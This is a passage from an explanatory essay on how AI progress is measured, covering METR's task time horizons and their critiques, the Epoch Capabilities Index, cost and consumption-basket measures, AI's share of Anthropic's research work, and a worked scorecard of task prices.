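METR, the nonprofit that ran the developer trials, measures what models can get done. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take, and the model usually works much faster.

The original version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest were questions that take a few seconds, such as which of four files is a particular kind of program. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Working out the rules for converting data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a stock-trading simulation run much faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

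METR pays people with relevant experience to attempt the tasks and, for most of them, averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person.) An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time people take, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

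Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

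### The latest values

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

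Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Based on the figures in the table, it doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's 80% horizon as about four hours. It also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, that the best models available in late 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

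Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to try it. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, each horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An untested possibility is that METR's best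 programmers attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make growth look slower than it was.

### What a time horizon leaves out

A longer horizon is good evidence that models can do tasks on their own that earlier models could not. Many of those tasks are newly possible for someone who can't program and can't afford to hire a programmer. But the horizon can't show whether models can produce results that no one has produced before, because at least one person had already completed each task in the original set.

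METR's time horizon also counts a remembered solution the same as one the model works out. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so models have probably not been trained on the answers, but they may have learned the standard methods very well. METR notes that agents tend to finish faster than people partly because they have less to look up. The horizon also leaves out cost, so a success counts the same whether the model spends $1 or $1,000 on the task.

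The most common criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences from real work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

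In newer evidence from inside the companies, Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap may come from differences in how familiar the people being timed were with the work. When METR tested repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect experienced staff, this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. A difference in who was timed can't easily explain that slower growth.

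*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new task set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

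### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks to compare about 200 models over a longer period. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains.

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. In its simplest form, the expected score is

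score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

Suppose model X took only an easy test and scored 73%, and model Y took only a hard test and scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The third model is therefore two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the tests are three units apart. X is one unit above the easy test and Y is level with the hard one, so Y is two units more capable than X, even though they took no test in common. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

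Ho and colleagues also combined the capability scores with data on training, and estimated that the computing needed to train a model of the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. This is a price measure of the kind Nordhaus used, but it covers the developer's training cost, which may be very different from what a user pays for an answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five submissions and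 no outside tools, so it may not reward what recent training has improved. It also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

The index doesn't separate recall from discovery. A model can score higher by remembering more facts or by solving harder problems, and the method converts both gains into the same units.

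### Steady or explosive?

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the chart's scale. On a linear chart, the step from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 is as large as all the earlier progress combined, because the time horizon rose from near zero to 6 hours and then from 6 to 12. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same space, that step is only one of about ten and a half doublings from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

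Both charts show task length accurately. The dispute is over which better reflects ability, and nobody knows whether going from 6 hours to 12 is a larger improvement than going from one minute to two. A slightly harder task can take someone many times as long, so a chart in hours may exaggerate modest differences in ability.

Equal distances on a logarithmic chart of task length don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

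The Epoch index has a similar problem because the S-curve determines the size of its units. The formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve could rank the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, so a trend that looks straight under one curve could look bent under another. If benchmark developers began writing multi-step reasoning problems just as reasoning models appeared, the index might also speed up partly because the tests now favored those models. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from single-step questions to long projects, so METR's agreement with the index is weaker confirmation than it seems.

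These objections barely change how models rank, but they do much more to weaken claims that AI became "twice as capable" or that its progress is exponential in some general sense. Dollars and hours are useful measures because people can compare them with what they would have spent otherwise.

### A basket of ordinary uses

In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (Marginal Revolution, July 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen proposed measuring progress on the tasks people use models for. Most tests use very hard problems, but people ask for legal advice, travel plans and changes to recipes. Cowen would weight each use by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it. He expected such a measure to show enormous progress since 2022 and much less in the future, because an answer that is already correct can't improve much.

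That forecast is plausible for a fixed list of uses, but the list changes. In 2022 almost nobody would have included asking a model to build a whole program. Cowen notes that economists have the same difficulty measuring living standards, because the result depends on whether they use the old basket of goods or the new one. A list from 2022 would omit most tasks that became possible later, while a list from 2026 includes tasks that had no price in 2022. Hicks's method can provide at least a rough estimate of the missing prices.

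Correct answers can keep getting cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of reaching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Because that range is so wide, a single figure for "the price of AI" is of little use. A low price may also reflect a small model trained on material resembling the test.

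### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Another functional measure is the share of real work that AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

An increase that fast is hard to explain without a large improvement in the models or in how staff use them. But the share alone doesn't show whether Claude took over existing work or did work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and Claude leads one of them. If staff hand it 25 more, the laboratory saves labor and Claude leads 26% of projects. If staff keep their 99 and Claude starts 34 extra projects, the laboratory gets more research done and Claude leads 35 out of 134, which is also 26%.

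How fast the company's models improve is closer to a measure of results. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in the fall of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

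Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If so, the company's models should improve far more than twice as fast, unless most of the extra work adds little or something other than labor limits progress. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them, so exaggeration probably explains some of the gap between reported productivity and model progress.

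### Does more computing keep helping?

None of these measures shows whether a model retrieved an answer or worked it out. Cunningham noted that extra computing keeps helping for much longer on unsolved problems than on questions with known answers, so measuring when it stops helping might show which of these the model did.

Suppose a model has stored the answers to 40 of 100 factual questions and retrieves a stored answer in 90% of attempts. It will get about 36 right with one attempt per question and nearly 40 with two, and further attempts add almost nothing. Now suppose it has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 open problems on any attempt. It will solve about 2 with one attempt each, 18 with ten and 87 with a hundred.

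The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person get the same improvement for their money. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. For this comparison, METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2. Improving the speed by 1% took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500.

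Six AI models started from an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so beyond a few thousand dollars a person was the better investment. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original. This fits Cunningham's account, in which a model runs through the known tricks and then stops making progress. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

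The shape of the curve alone may not show whether a model is discovering a result or recalling it. A model that recalls a published proof in 2% of attempts will produce the same curve as one that discovers the proof in 2% of attempts. A literature search can also keep improving for a long time if the paper is hard to find.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model retrieved a recorded answer. Cunningham points out that many different-looking problems reduce to a few standard ones with well-known methods. A model may solve a new problem of this kind on its first attempt, even though nobody had recorded the answer, and more computing then adds nothing. The curve can also be flat because the model is stuck, as GPT-6 Astra was on most of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's test.

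Researchers also have to rule out changes in the surrounding software. Cunningham cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. If researchers change the software when they raise the budget, they can't tell which change helped.

The test is more convincing when combined with a closed-book comparison. If a model needs a hundred attempts without an old paper and only one with it, the extra attempts mostly made up for the missing paper. If the paper makes no difference and more attempts still help, discovery is the better explanation, provided the model didn't already know the solution from training.

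### A worked scorecard

A scorecard can have two parts, one for the price of tasks at a fixed quality and one for tasks that have become possible for the first time. For the imaginary university department, the first part lists tasks it already paid for. Prices include the cost of failed attempts and of the time someone spends checking the result.

| Task and required quality | Price last year | Price now | Bought last year | Bought now |
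|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, 95% correct | $0.50 | $0.10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Document summary, no major omissions | $10 | $4 | 100 | 120 |
| Software bug fixed, all tests passed | $50 | $25 | 20 | 30 |

Last year's purchases cost $2,500 at the old prices and would cost $1,000 now, which is 60% less. This year's purchases cost $1,730, which is 67% less than the $5,200 they would have cost at the old prices. The second percentage is larger because the department now asks many more factual questions, whose price fell the most. A careful scorecard would give both percentages. By the same method as before, the gain on these three tasks is about $2,485.

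The second part lists tasks that the department could not have had within its budget last year:

| Task | Earlier price | Most the department would pay | Price now | Completed | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom program | $6,000 | $500 | $100 | 8 | New to the user |
| Proof of an open conjecture | None | $1,500 | $900 | 1 | New to the world |

The programs are worth $1,600 to the department, as before. The proof cost $900, for three attempts at $250 each and $150 of checking, which leaves a gain of $600. The total for newly possible tasks is therefore $2,200.

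The department could add the two totals, but the second is less reliable. It can take the prices in the first table from its receipts, whereas the second table depends on its guess about what it would have paid. If the most it would have paid for a program was $300, and it still wanted all eight, the gain on programs falls from $1,600 to $800. The dollar values are also irrelevant to someone assessing danger, who needs to know which harmful tasks have entered the second table and for whom.

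Entries can also change. Next year the custom programs move to the first table, with a starting price of $100. If someone discovers that a proof of the conjecture had already been published and that a $50 search would have found it, the proof no longer belongs in the second table, because the department paid $900 for something it could have had for $50.
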